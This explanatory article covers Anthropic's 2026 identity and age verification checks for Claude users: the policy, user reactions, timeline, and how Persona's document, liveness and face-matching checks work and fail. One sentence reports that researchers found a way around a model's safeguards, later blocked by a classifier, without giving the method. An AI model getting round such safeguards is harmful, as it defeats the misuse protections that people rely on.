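# Government ID checks for Claude users

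## What Anthropic introduced in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI assistant Claude, began asking some Claude users to prove their identity with a government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. It announced the checks on a help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, whose first version was dated 13 April. Anthropic wrote that it was rolling out identity verification "for a few use cases". Users asked to verify would need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, a phone or computer with a camera, and about five minutes. Another US company, Persona Identities, would run the check and hold the images.

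Anthropic said the ID checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with legal obligations. It introduced these purposes with a general principle: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." The first two purposes overlap a good deal, since the usage policies define what counts as abuse. The third is less clear, because Anthropic didn't name a law that required it to check users' IDs.

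Further down, the page lists reasons Anthropic might ban an account after verification, which give some idea of what the company hoped to find out. The reasons are repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, use by someone under 18, and account creation from an unsupported location, meaning a place where Anthropic does not allow people to use Claude. A passport shows its holder's age and nationality, but nationality is not the same as location. This difference became important in October, when Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand.

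Anthropic did not say what the "few use cases" were, which of Claude's capabilities could trigger the prompt, or how many people it expected to ask. Engadget asked the company and on 16 April updated *Anthropic will ask Claude users to verify their identities* (2026) with its reply, which was that the checks applied to a small number of cases in which Anthropic saw signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behavior". That is narrower than the help page, which listed "routine platform integrity checks" among the reasons for a prompt. Those sound like something that can happen to a user who has done nothing unusual.

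Anthropic did not update the page to match its spokesperson's statement. A comparison of the April and June versions saved on Diffchecker, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows that the only substantive difference is in the instructions for appeals. Users reading the page in June therefore learned no more about who would face a check than users in April.

ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not said what percentage of users would encounter the check. In June, a spokesperson again declined to give TechCrunch (2026) a figure. Claude has an estimated tens of millions of users a month, so even a "small" share could be a lot of people. For example, one in a thousand of 20 million users is 20,000.

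Some coverage overstated the requirement. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* opened by saying that Claude users would soon need government ID to use the service, which was far more than Anthropic had announced. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, correctly reported that the check was not a blanket requirement and that basic access did not depend on it. Part of the anger that followed may have been a response to TechRadar's version.

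### Accounts before the checks, and three terms

Claude answers questions, drafts and edits text, and writes computer code. Individuals use the Free plan or one of two paid plans, Pro and Max, while businesses have separate subscriptions. Anthropic had never routinely asked people for an identity document to open an account. As the Miami Herald described it, people signed up for chatbots, clicked past some terms and started typing. Anthropic did require users to be at least 18, but for most of them the rule appeared only in the fine print. The company also had payment card details for paying subscribers.

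A story that a father told in April on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, shows how little that established. His 15-year-old son had been paying for a Max subscription, and neither of them knew of the age rule. Anthropic then paused the account, wrote that it had found signals of use by a child, and asked for ID to show that the holder was 18 or older. It also refunded the month, which the father appreciated, and the son moved to OpenAI's coding tool. The story comes from one anonymous parent, but nothing in it contradicts Anthropic's published rules.

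Much of the argument about Anthropic's ID checks centered on a comparison with banks. Banks must by law establish who their customers are, largely to stop criminals from moving money under false names. This duty is known as "know your customer", or KYC. Other firms have borrowed the phrase for their own checks, and the Free Press Journal applied it to Anthropic's. The procedures are similar, but a bank that skips the check breaks the law, whereas Anthropic pointed to no comparable statute for AI assistants.

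Identity verification, one way of carrying out KYC, means checking that a user is a particular real person, in this case by examining a government document and sometimes comparing its photo with a selfie. Age assurance means checking only whether a user is old enough, which a service can do with or without learning who the user is. Persona sells both. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, it supplies the game platform Roblox with facial age estimation, in which software guesses an age from a face without needing a name. A passport shows both age and identity. In the father's complaint, Anthropic wanted to know the boy's age, but the proof it asked for would also have revealed his identity.

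People easily confuse age checks with identity checks, partly because of how the industry developed. Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) counted 25 US states with some form of age verification law by April 2026, most of which require only "commercially reasonable" technology. Dozens of vendors had appeared to meet the demand, and many had started out doing know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks for financial institutions. Websites that must find out whether their visitors are adults therefore often use companies that began by verifying identities.

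### The reaction

According to Engadget, the most common question was why anyone should need to verify their identity to use a chatbot, especially when Anthropic already had its paying subscribers' credit cards. One Hacker News commenter argued that banks have already checked cardholders, and that Anthropic can see a suspicious user's prompts, usage and payment history. The commenter also argued that attackers with state backing or a supply of stolen cards can get stolen or even genuine IDs, so the check barely hinders the people it is meant to stop. In the commenter's view, everyone else takes on a new and more serious risk, because a leaked ID scan helps impersonators and is harder to remedy than a leaked card, which is easy to replace.

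Two of the replies weaken the first step of the argument. In some countries people under 18 can hold a payment card, and a banned user can get another card and open another account. The rules on age and repeat offences apply to people, but a card identifies a means of payment. Users on the Free plan don't have to give a card at all. The replies don't affect the rest of the argument, which is about determined attackers and who is harmed by a leak.

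Other users objected that Anthropic was not required to check IDs. One refused to show any ID until their country had "actual KYC laws for LLM access" (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude). Another said they might show ID to a company they already dealt with if it could demonstrate a legal obligation or another valid ground under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But they dealt with Anthropic, not Persona. Persona's investors and its recent troubles at the chat platform Discord put off many others.

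The vagueness about use cases also annoyed people. One commenter complained that Anthropic hadn't specified when it would ask for ID, and another called this "the only relevant question". A third pointed to the list of reasons for bans, but was told that these explained why an account might be closed after the check, not why the check was required. A few users guessed that a request for ID meant a ban was already on the way, and that Anthropic wanted the document so that the ban would apply to the person and not only the account. They thought it made sense to leave without handing it over. The help page's sparse wording did little to discourage this guess.

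Commenters also raised larger fears. One imagined a whistleblower who uses Claude to prepare a submission to a regulator and then has to identify himself to a corporation halfway through. Another recalled that people in the Soviet Union had to register their typewriters.

Fewer commenters defended the checks. One guessed that Anthropic wanted to keep out users in North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, and expected a fair number of mistakes. When someone objected that these users would pay young Americans to verify accounts for them, a commenter replied that this would still raise their costs and create new chances to catch them, just as money-laundering rules are worth having although they don't end crime. The analogy is reasonable, but how well it holds depends on the price of hiring someone to verify an account. A commenter who identified as Chinese said it was about $7 on Xianyu, an online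 marketplace in China. The figure is unverified, but if it is roughly right, a verified account costs less than half of the $20 that another commenter gave as the monthly price of a subscription.

The guess about foreign users was close to The Information's reading of the policy. The technology news site called the checks the latest of several steps, over about a year, to keep people in countries the US views as adversaries from using Anthropic's most advanced AI. Until then, Chinese businesses, including big technology firms, had been getting around the company's restrictions. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week of the announcement and switched to OpenAI's equivalent over the weekend. He didn't know whether he had lost access because of the new rule.

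The market research firm Forrester made a fuller case for the checks a little later in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Its analysts observed that banking, insurance, healthcare and the public sector have long required strong proof of identity for high-risk, high-value transactions. In their view, Anthropic believes that AI systems now provide such transactions, especially AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). They expected the checks to reduce attacks, make it easier to track what each user does, and deter hackers to some extent. The same reasoning doesn't support checking everyone. They wrote that someone who asks for a summary of a sports team's strategy needs no more identification than someone using a search engine. They also expected frustrated users to switch to rivals or run their own models.

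The Free Press Journal reported that some users called the requirement a "dealbreaker" and said they had cancelled, and several Hacker News commenters wrote the same. Neither source gives a count, and people who are content with a policy seldom post about it, so these posts are decent evidence of what users objected to but not of how many objected.

### The surge of March 2026

The help page appeared about six weeks after Claude had become the most downloaded app in the United States, in large part because of a dispute over surveillance. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. On Friday 27 February, it lost the contract and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Within hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal, although the Defense Department had agreed to similar limits in that deal,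 according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By Saturday Claude had passed ChatGPT in US downloads. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, put OpenAI's contract at $200 million and described a boycott by the company's users.

Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said more than a million people were signing up for Claude every day, according to Newswav's *Claude sees record sign ups*. An Anthropic spokesperson said daily users had more than tripled since the start of the year and paid subscribers had doubled, according to Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff*.

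An outside estimate is similar. TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* quoted the market intelligence firm Similarweb, which estimated that 11.3 million people were using Claude's phone apps on 2 March, up from roughly 4 million at the start of January and 5 million at the start of February. Use of the apps alone had nearly tripled in two months, with most of the growth coming after the start of February.

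Some newcomers may have come for reasons other than principle. CNN reported that in the same few days, Anthropic made it easier to import history from other chatbots and gave Free plan users a memory feature previously limited to paying users. But many people had publicly cited surveillance as their reason for leaving ChatGPT and had praised Anthropic for its stand. In April, Anthropic was asking some customers for a passport and a picture of their face.

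One Hacker News commenter, who had been paying since March 2025 and so was not part of the surge, immediately cancelled a Max subscription and called Anthropic hypocrites who had only pretended to resist the Pentagon. The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had refused to let a government use Claude against a population, and it can hold to that while asking some of its own customers for ID. Still, Engadget also reported that a major investor in Persona was Founders Fund, the venture firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, who is chairman of the surveillance company Palantir. A user who had switched to Claude in March over surveillance could reasonably have felt let down.

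### Chronology

The main dates, all in 2026:

- 13 April: date of the first version of Anthropic's help page on identity verification.
- 16 April: Anthropic tells Engadget that the checks apply to "a small number of cases".
- June: Anthropic publishes a revised privacy policy with a new section on checks of age and identity.
- 17 June: Anthropic changes the appeals process on the help page, as one of its staff, Thariq Shihipar, confirms.
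- 8 July: the revised policy takes effect for the Free, Pro and Max plans.
- After June, exact date uncertain: Anthropic adds unnamed "fraud prevention partners" to the help page, alongside Persona.
- 30 October: Tech Times UK reports that Russian passport holders say they lost their accounts after identity checks; Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

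## Which users are asked for identification, and when

Anthropic says Claude users may be asked for ID when they try to use "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of "other safety and compliance measures". It used these phrases in April and was still using them in November, but it has never defined them. Readers can only infer what they cover from Anthropic's other documents, its staff's comments to reporters and the accounts of users who were asked for ID.

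### "Certain capabilities"

Taken at face value, this means that some part of Claude stays locked until the user shows ID.

The events of June suggest that Anthropic wasn't checking IDs for its most powerful models. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It would have had a way if every Fable 5 user had already shown a passport. Fable 5 came back on 1 July for users around the world, and Anthropic didn't mention ID as a condition. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity, which is different from asking ordinary users for ID.

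Users' reports give little evidence of which product prompts an ID request. The subscriber in New Zealand whose complaint appeared in Tech Times UK used both Claude and Claude Code for work and personal projects, but the published details don't link the request to either product. The Beijing start-up founder lost access to Claude Code altogether, which isn't the same as being asked for ID before using it.

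This trigger has the least supporting evidence. Anthropic may have been referring to a feature that few people use, or it may have wanted wording broad enough to cover features it had not yet released.

### Routine platform integrity checks

Internet companies generally use "platform integrity" to mean their work against fake, stolen, automated and duplicate accounts, and Anthropic probably means something similar. The word "routine" is puzzling, because the company's spokesperson tied the checks in April to signs of fraud or abuse.

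The most plausible way to reconcile the two descriptions is that Anthropic's systems routinely monitor every account, but only users whose accounts look suspicious are asked for ID. A user in Georgia who lost access reported getting a message from Anthropic that outlines a process of this kind, in which automated systems pick up "signals" and staff review them. Nobody has independently confirmed that the message is genuine, and it explained a ban, not a request for ID.

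Anthropic hasn't published a list of the signals that can lead to an ID check. Frequent travel or a payment card shared with a relative might produce such signals, but that is a guess. Users who are asked for ID therefore have no good way to tell whether something they did caused the request.

### Other safety and compliance measures

This is a catch-all, but two parts of it are reasonably clear. Anthropic wants to keep out people under 18 and people in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

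Both aims were clear from Anthropic's original list of reasons for a ban on the help page, which included the age rule and the limits on where people can use Claude. By late August, Anthropic had cut the list to repeated violations of its usage policy or terms of service. The age and location rules still applied, but they were no longer on the list.

"Compliance" suggests a law, but the purposes given in Anthropic's privacy policy don't indicate which one. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) summarised them as account administration, enforcing the terms of service, and investigating fraud or security issues. "Account administration" seems broad enough to cover almost any ID check.

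### The privacy policy of June 2026

Anthropic published a revised privacy policy on 8 June, to take effect on 8 July. The revision introduced a category called Verification Data. According to ConductAtlas, which compares versions of the policy, the new section begins, "In certain circumstances, we may ask you to verify your age or identity." Much of the revision concerned other subjects. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also describes changes on the data that passes between Claude and connected apps, on research studies and on how the company promotes its services.

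The next sentence, which lists the data Anthropic will collect, begins "If you choose to do so". That wording makes the check sound more optional than it is likely to feel. A user can refuse, but Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page what happens to someone who ignores the request.

The revision covers only the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. It does not apply to Claude Team, Claude Enterprise, the Claude Developer Platform (which programmers use to build Claude into their own software) or anything else under Anthropic's commercial terms. Someone who uses Claude on a personal subscription at home and an Enterprise account at work has agreed to the new clause only for the personal subscription.

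Anthropic began asking some people for passports and selfies in April, almost three months before a policy with a separate category for that data took effect. The policy therefore partly documented an existing practice.

Many readers nonetheless took it as a new demand, and in June two Anthropic employees tried to calm them. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, said the requirement applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. According to SC Media, he said Anthropic wanted to let those users appeal instead of suspending them outright. Thariq Shihipar, a software engineer at the company, wrote much the same on X. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mistakenly called him a spokesperson.

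### Whether the narrow account fits the policy

Aciman's description of what Anthropic does doesn't strictly contradict the privacy policy, which sets out what the company may do. Anthropic could reserve the right to ask any consumer user for ID and then ask only a few suspicious ones.

The help page is harder to reconcile with what he said. If some capabilities require ID, users who want them will be asked for it, whether or not Anthropic has flagged their accounts. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* made a similar point about routine integrity checks, fraud prevention and security investigations, which are "not the same thing as a one-off appeal".

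The order of events also differs. In Aciman's version, Anthropic flags an account and the user shows ID to appeal. On the help page, the user shows ID, may then lose the account, and appeals afterwards through a separate form. Both could happen, even to the same person, but the ID check sounds helpful to the user only in Aciman's version.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "update". Shihipar said that "the update" applied to a small subset of users, but Anthropic made two changes that month, the new privacy policy of 8 June and the edit of 17 June to the appeals instructions on the help page. The Next Web gave 17 June as the date of the "updated identity verification policy", which suggests that people were confusing the two. If Shihipar meant the edit to the appeals instructions, he was probably right that it affected few people, and he wasn't promising anything about who might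 have to show ID. This explanation fits Aciman's remarks less well, because SC Media presented them as a clarification of the privacy policy.

The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026) said in its summary that the policy update meant a "small subset" of flagged accounts could have to provide ID, but the policy clause contains no such limit. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted that Anthropic had not specified what the "certain circumstances" were.

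The Miami Herald observed that Anthropic has not explained what gets an account flagged. If Anthropic flags an account whenever it decides to check the holder's ID, the assurance that only flagged users face checks is true by definition and gives users very little information.

Aciman's account probably describes most of the requests that Anthropic was sending in June. It matches the April statement, which different reporters obtained for a different reason. But users can't rely on it as a limit. When Anthropic rewrote the help page over the summer, it changed details as small as whether users could take the selfie with a webcam (the new version requires a phone). It kept the phrases "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks", though it could easily have replaced them with Aciman's description.

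### The rumour about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The new privacy policy drew attention in the same weeks that Anthropic's two newest models were offline, and some people concluded that the outage explained the policy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic's motive might be to make the models available again. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explained the reasoning behind the rumour, which was that the government had barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic could satisfy it by readmitting only users who proved they were US citizens.

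The idea was understandable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A company under such an order would have had an obvious use for passport checks.

The dates mostly suggest that the order didn't prompt the ID checks. Anthropic put up the help page on 13 April, two months before the order. It published the privacy policy on 8 June and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day. The order arrived by letter on 12 June, four days after the policy, so the clause can't have been a response to it. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

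The end of the episode also counts against the rumour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users globally the next day, a week before the privacy policy took effect. Nobody had to prove US citizenship to get it back. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, including early access to new models for testing and faster sharing of information about misuse, but it did not commit to checking users' IDs.

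The checks would have been a poor way to sort citizens from non-citizens. Anthropic accepts driving licences, and Gizmodo pointed out that in most US states these don't record citizenship, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one. Anthropic would have had to require passports or something equivalent.

Shihipar denied the rumour, writing that the update was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". He was almost certainly right on that specific point.

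The dates don't rule out a looser connection. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had spent the previous ten weeks working closely with the US government on the approach behind the 2 June executive order on AI. That work would have begun about 21 April, so Anthropic knew a good deal about the government's concerns when it published the policy, though perhaps not when it launched the checks. Concern about who was using its models in China and elsewhere was older still. Shihipar's denial covers two models and doesn't address whether government pressure in general influenced the policy. The Next Web found the timing hard to separate from those tensions, and the Miami Herald added that Anthropic had confidentially filed on 1 June to go public, which gave it another reason to show regulators that it knew its customers. These motives are plausible, but neither outlet had direct evidence for them.

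The dates also aren't evidence of what will happen in the future. If the government issued a similar order next year, Anthropic would already have a supplier and a privacy clause.

### How Claude checks age

Anthropic enforces its minimum age of 18 in at least two ways, and neither has to begin with an ID.

One age check relies on app stores, which new laws in certain US states require to verify users' ages and share the information with developers, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. If the App Store or Play Store lists someone as under 18, that person can't create a Claude account or sign in through the mobile app. Anthropic can't correct a mistake, so the user must ask Apple, Google, or the parent who set the age in a family account. Anthropic never asks for ID in this process. It is introducing the restriction state by state.

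The other check, for age, depends on how people use Claude. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. By the spring, Anthropic was pausing at least some of these accounts and giving users a chance to prove their age. SQ Magazine's *Anthropic Introduces Age Checks and ID Verification for Claude* reported that another company, Yoti, handles these age checks, while Persona handles identity checks. Several outlets missed the distinction, including Gizmodo, which described Persona's system as age verification throughout.

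*Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account, posted by a user in Colorado on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. In early May, Seamus got an email from Anthropic saying that its team had found signals of use by a child and had paused his account. He had 28 days to respond, either by letting software estimate his age from his face or by providing an ID or another form of identification. He didn't yet have an ID, and the face check kept failing to determine his age.

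He posted again on 22 November. This time he had used Yoti's app, which offered a liveness check that involved saying three words shown on the screen. His phone's screen reader read them to him through an earphone. The app still couldn't estimate his age, so he photographed his state ID, with some difficulty. To finish, he had to scan a code shown on a second device, and the only one he had was a school laptop, where he expected Claude to be blocked. It wasn't, and he got back in more than six months after the pause. Either Anthropic didn't enforce the 28-day limit or it gave him another chance.

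For people like Seamus, an age check becomes an ID check when the software can't estimate their age. An adult who looks young might reasonably expect this, but Seamus had trouble positioning his face for the camera, which has nothing to do with how old he looks. His ID shows that he was an adult by November, but it isn't clear from his posts whether the flag in May was a mistake.

Seamus's case closely matches the process Aciman outlined in June. Anthropic had flagged and paused Seamus's account without closing it permanently, and he described the verification link as his means of appeal. Aciman and Shihipar may have been thinking largely of age checks, which would explain why their description is narrower than the list on the help page. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and the new clause covers age and identity in the same sentence.

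### Checks on organisations

Anthropic extended the checks to organisations between late June and late August. It now writes that it is rolling out "identity and business verification for a few use cases", with the same triggers as before. The page had the same text in early November.

Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation needs its legal name, address and business registration number. They also need their own government photo ID and a phone with a camera, in case Persona asks for a live selfie. An incorrect registration number is now one of the reasons a check can fail, along with blurry photos and expired documents.

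The requirements are lighter than those of banks, which commonly have to find out who owns and controls a company before opening an account for it. Anthropic doesn't mention owners or directors. In many countries anyone can look up a company's name, address and registration number in a public register, so knowing them doesn't prove a connection to the company. The photo ID shows that the person verifying is real, but not that they work there. Persona or Anthropic may check the link in another way, such as by asking for further documents, but Anthropic doesn't mention this on the help page.

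Anthropic hasn't said which organisations it asks for verification, or what position the person who verifies must hold. It separately vets organisations that want fewer restrictions in cybersecurity or biology, and it hasn't said whether business verification is part of that vetting.

It's also unclear which plans business verification applies to. Most organisations are presumably on Team, Enterprise or the Developer Platform, all of which Anthropic excluded from its July privacy changes. Yet the help page refers everyone, including people verifying for a business, to the privacy policy for details of how Anthropic handles their data. The clause written for ID scans may therefore not cover an office manager who scans her passport so that her employer can keep using Claude.

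## How a photo ID and selfie check works, and how it fails

Once Anthropic decides to check someone, the user deals mainly with Persona's software. Persona sells a set of tools, and each customer chooses which ones to use and how strict to make them. Persona tells users on its help site that the business requesting the check decides what it needs, gets the result and decides what happens next. Anthropic hasn't published its settings, so Persona's documentation shows what the check can do but not which options Anthropic uses. Anthropic's help page and users' reports describe some of what the check does for Claude.

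The clearest outline of the steps is in *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации* (Balakirev, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti that relays an account from the newspaper Izvestia. A notice at login sends the user to an "Anthropic Verification Portal", where they select the country that issued their passport, upload a photo of it and take a selfie while turning their head. They can't use Claude until they finish. This account is second-hand, but it fits Persona's documentation, and it suggests that a user who ignores the request loses access.

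### The document

The software needs the issuing country to judge whether an ID is genuine, because a Polish identity card and a Texas driving licence, for example, have different layouts and security features. Persona's *Government ID Verification* reports coverage of more than 200 countries and territories, and each customer can choose which countries and types of ID to accept. Persona's *Verification Checks* lists an ID from a country the customer hasn't allowed under "fraud", alongside a selfie that doesn't match the ID, so an honest person whose passport is from one of those countries could end up in that category. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" but doesn't list the exceptions.

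Next, the user photographs the document. Anthropic requires an original, physical, government-issued ID with a photo. It must be legible, undamaged and in date. Passports, driving licences, national identity cards, and state or provincial ID cards all qualify. Anthropic also lists what it refuses. It gives no reasons, though some are easy to guess:

- **Photocopies, scans, screenshots and photos of a photo.** The document check is supposed to establish that someone possesses a genuine ID, and a scan shows only that they possess a scan. Copying can also hide signs of tampering. Persona's software can take PDFs, so this is probably a choice by Anthropic and not a technical limit.
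- **Mobile driving licences and other digital IDs.** Persona advertises that it accepts digital IDs alongside physical ones, so Anthropic could presumably allow them. Why it doesn't is unclear.
- **Temporary paper IDs.** These tend to have fewer security features to examine, and some have no photo.
- **Student cards, employee badges, library cards and bank cards.** No government issued them.

The software then extracts details such as the name, date of birth and expiry date from the printed text. Many IDs carry some of the same details in machine-readable form, such as the lines of characters at the foot of a passport's photo page or the barcode on the back of a US driving licence. The passport lines include check digits calculated from the other characters, so after a careless alteration the digits no longer match. Comparing the printed and machine-readable versions is common industry practice.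 Persona's documentation describes the extraction and a barcode check, but Persona skips the barcode check if the customer doesn't ask for the back of the card.

Persona's software then tests the ID for forgery. *What is selfie identity verification, and how does it work?* (Stobierski, 2022), a guide on Persona's website updated in January 2026, describes visual checks tailored to each type of ID. Persona can also compare the details on the ID with what the user typed in, but this is optional. Persona offers government database lookups as a separate product, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses them. Without a lookup, the software judges whether the document looks genuine, and nobody checks with the issuer.

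The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity products, describes much the same general sequence as Persona's in its 2025 standard, *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*. The standard lists bad lighting and poor cameras among the difficulties, along with fake and stolen documents.

On current evidence, the document test is the weakest part of the process. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document checkers on IDs from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied with the help of department investigators. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and only one met the minimum on every measure. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted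 13.8% of fakes. A third rejected over 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of fakes.

The department anonymised the products, so we can't tell from these results how good Persona's is, or whether Persona took part. Two US states are also a narrow sample. Claude has users all over the world, and a vendor has probably seen fewer genuine examples of a rare identity card than of a California licence.

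### The selfie and the liveness check

Anthropic tells users that they "may" have to take a selfie. If they aren't asked for one, Persona marks the comparison between face and ID as "not applicable", and the check establishes only that someone photographed a document that looks genuine, so a thief with a stolen card could pass. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* reported in April that flagged users had to provide both an ID and a selfie, but Anthropic hasn't committed either way.

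By default, the software takes three pictures, with the user looking at the camera, then left, then right. Persona's *Selfie Verification* notes that customers can switch to a single front view. Claude users reported turning their heads, which suggests that Anthropic kept the three-picture default.

The liveness check looks for signs that the camera is seeing a real, present face. Stobierski describes several kinds of evidence:

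- the image itself, including skin texture, shadows and depth
- data stored with the image, such as when and where the user took it
- the response to a request, such as turning the head
- reflexes such as blinking, if the user records a video.

Persona also looks for "virtual cameras", meaning software that feeds images to the check in place of a real camera. Engineers call a liveness check "active" if the user has to do something and "passive" if the software only analyzes the images.

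Both kinds of check can reject real people and accept fakes. Stobierski writes that glasses can look like reflections on a screen and a low-resolution photo can look like a replay. He also concedes that deepfakes (faces generated or altered by software) can sometimes get past the check, a weakness Persona has little reason to exaggerate on its own website.

Homeland Security tested 6 active and 12 passive liveness systems in the same series. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one passive system, Paravision's, caught enough attacks to meet the minimum standard. It missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. An active system from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3% of attacks, wrongly rejected 4.8% of real people and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system missed no attacks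 but wrongly rejected about 6% of real people.

Certification tests can show better results than the government test. For example, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a face verification product from iProov that wrongly rejected 0.14% of users in an accredited laboratory and accepted none of the impostor attacks. iProov's product may be better than most of those in the government test, but the two tests used different attacks and conditions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that error rates also varied significantly between smartphones in an earlier round of government tests.

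### Comparing the two faces

If the selfie seems to show a live person, the software compares it with the portrait on the ID. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, describes the process. The software finds the face in each picture, straightens it and uses a neural network to convert it into a facial geometry template, which is a list of numbers. It compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the pictures as showing the same person.

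The face comparison can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, pictures of two different people score at or above the threshold, so an impostor passes. In a false non-match, two pictures of the same person score below it, so an honest user fails. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that fail.

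Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. Most pairs of photos of the same person score above 70 and most pairs of photos of different people score below 40, but a few of each fall in between. With the threshold at 40, nearly every honest user passes, and so do some impostors who resemble the person on the card. Raising it to 70 stops nearly all of those impostors but also fails an honest user whose passport photo is nine years old. Any threshold between the two lets in some impostors and fails some honest users. Better photos or a better algorithm can reduce both errors by pushing the two groups of scores further apart.

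The threshold is therefore a policy decision. Grother writes that the system's owner sets it. Neither Anthropic nor Persona has published the threshold that Claude's check uses.

Face-matching algorithms have improved a great deal. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that photos of different people would reach less than once in two million comparisons. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor photos, long gaps between photos, children's faces and injuries.

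Of Homeland Security's three tests, the one on selfie matching had the most encouraging results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that it involved 1,632 volunteers and 16 vendors. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten systems met the minimum standard and five met a stricter one. Paravision reported a false match rate below 0.01% and a false non-match rate below 0.08%. Three systems, however, failed genuine users more than half the time. Some failed before comparing any images because they couldn't properly crop the portrait from the ID.

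Even good systems make more false matches when the impostor resembles the cardholder. In the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the two were demographically similar. Testing with similar impostors is more realistic, since a thief with several stolen cards would pick one whose photo looks like him.

### Differences by age, sex and region of birth

The same threshold can be strict for one group and lax for another. Grother gives false match rates for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, all at a single threshold where the overall false match rate is about 1 in 33,000. The rates below are for comparisons within each group.

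| Group, by country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

This is one algorithm, and not the newest, but NIST finds similar differences in most algorithms it tests. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives a likely cause: developers may have trained an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

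A high false match rate among older Nigerian women means that one of them would have a better chance of passing the check with another's stolen ID, but it doesn't lock them out of Claude.

Wrongful failures have other causes. NIST attributes them largely to poor picture quality, such as underexposed photos of people with dark skin, overexposed photos of people with fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height. Aging can also cause them. Grother reports a test in which a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm searched for people among 1.6 million photos, ten years after their first picture. Among those first photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Claude's check should do much better because comparing two pictures is easier than searching a large collection, but a 24-year-old with an ID photo from school is still harder to match than a 45-year-old with a photo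 taken at 35.

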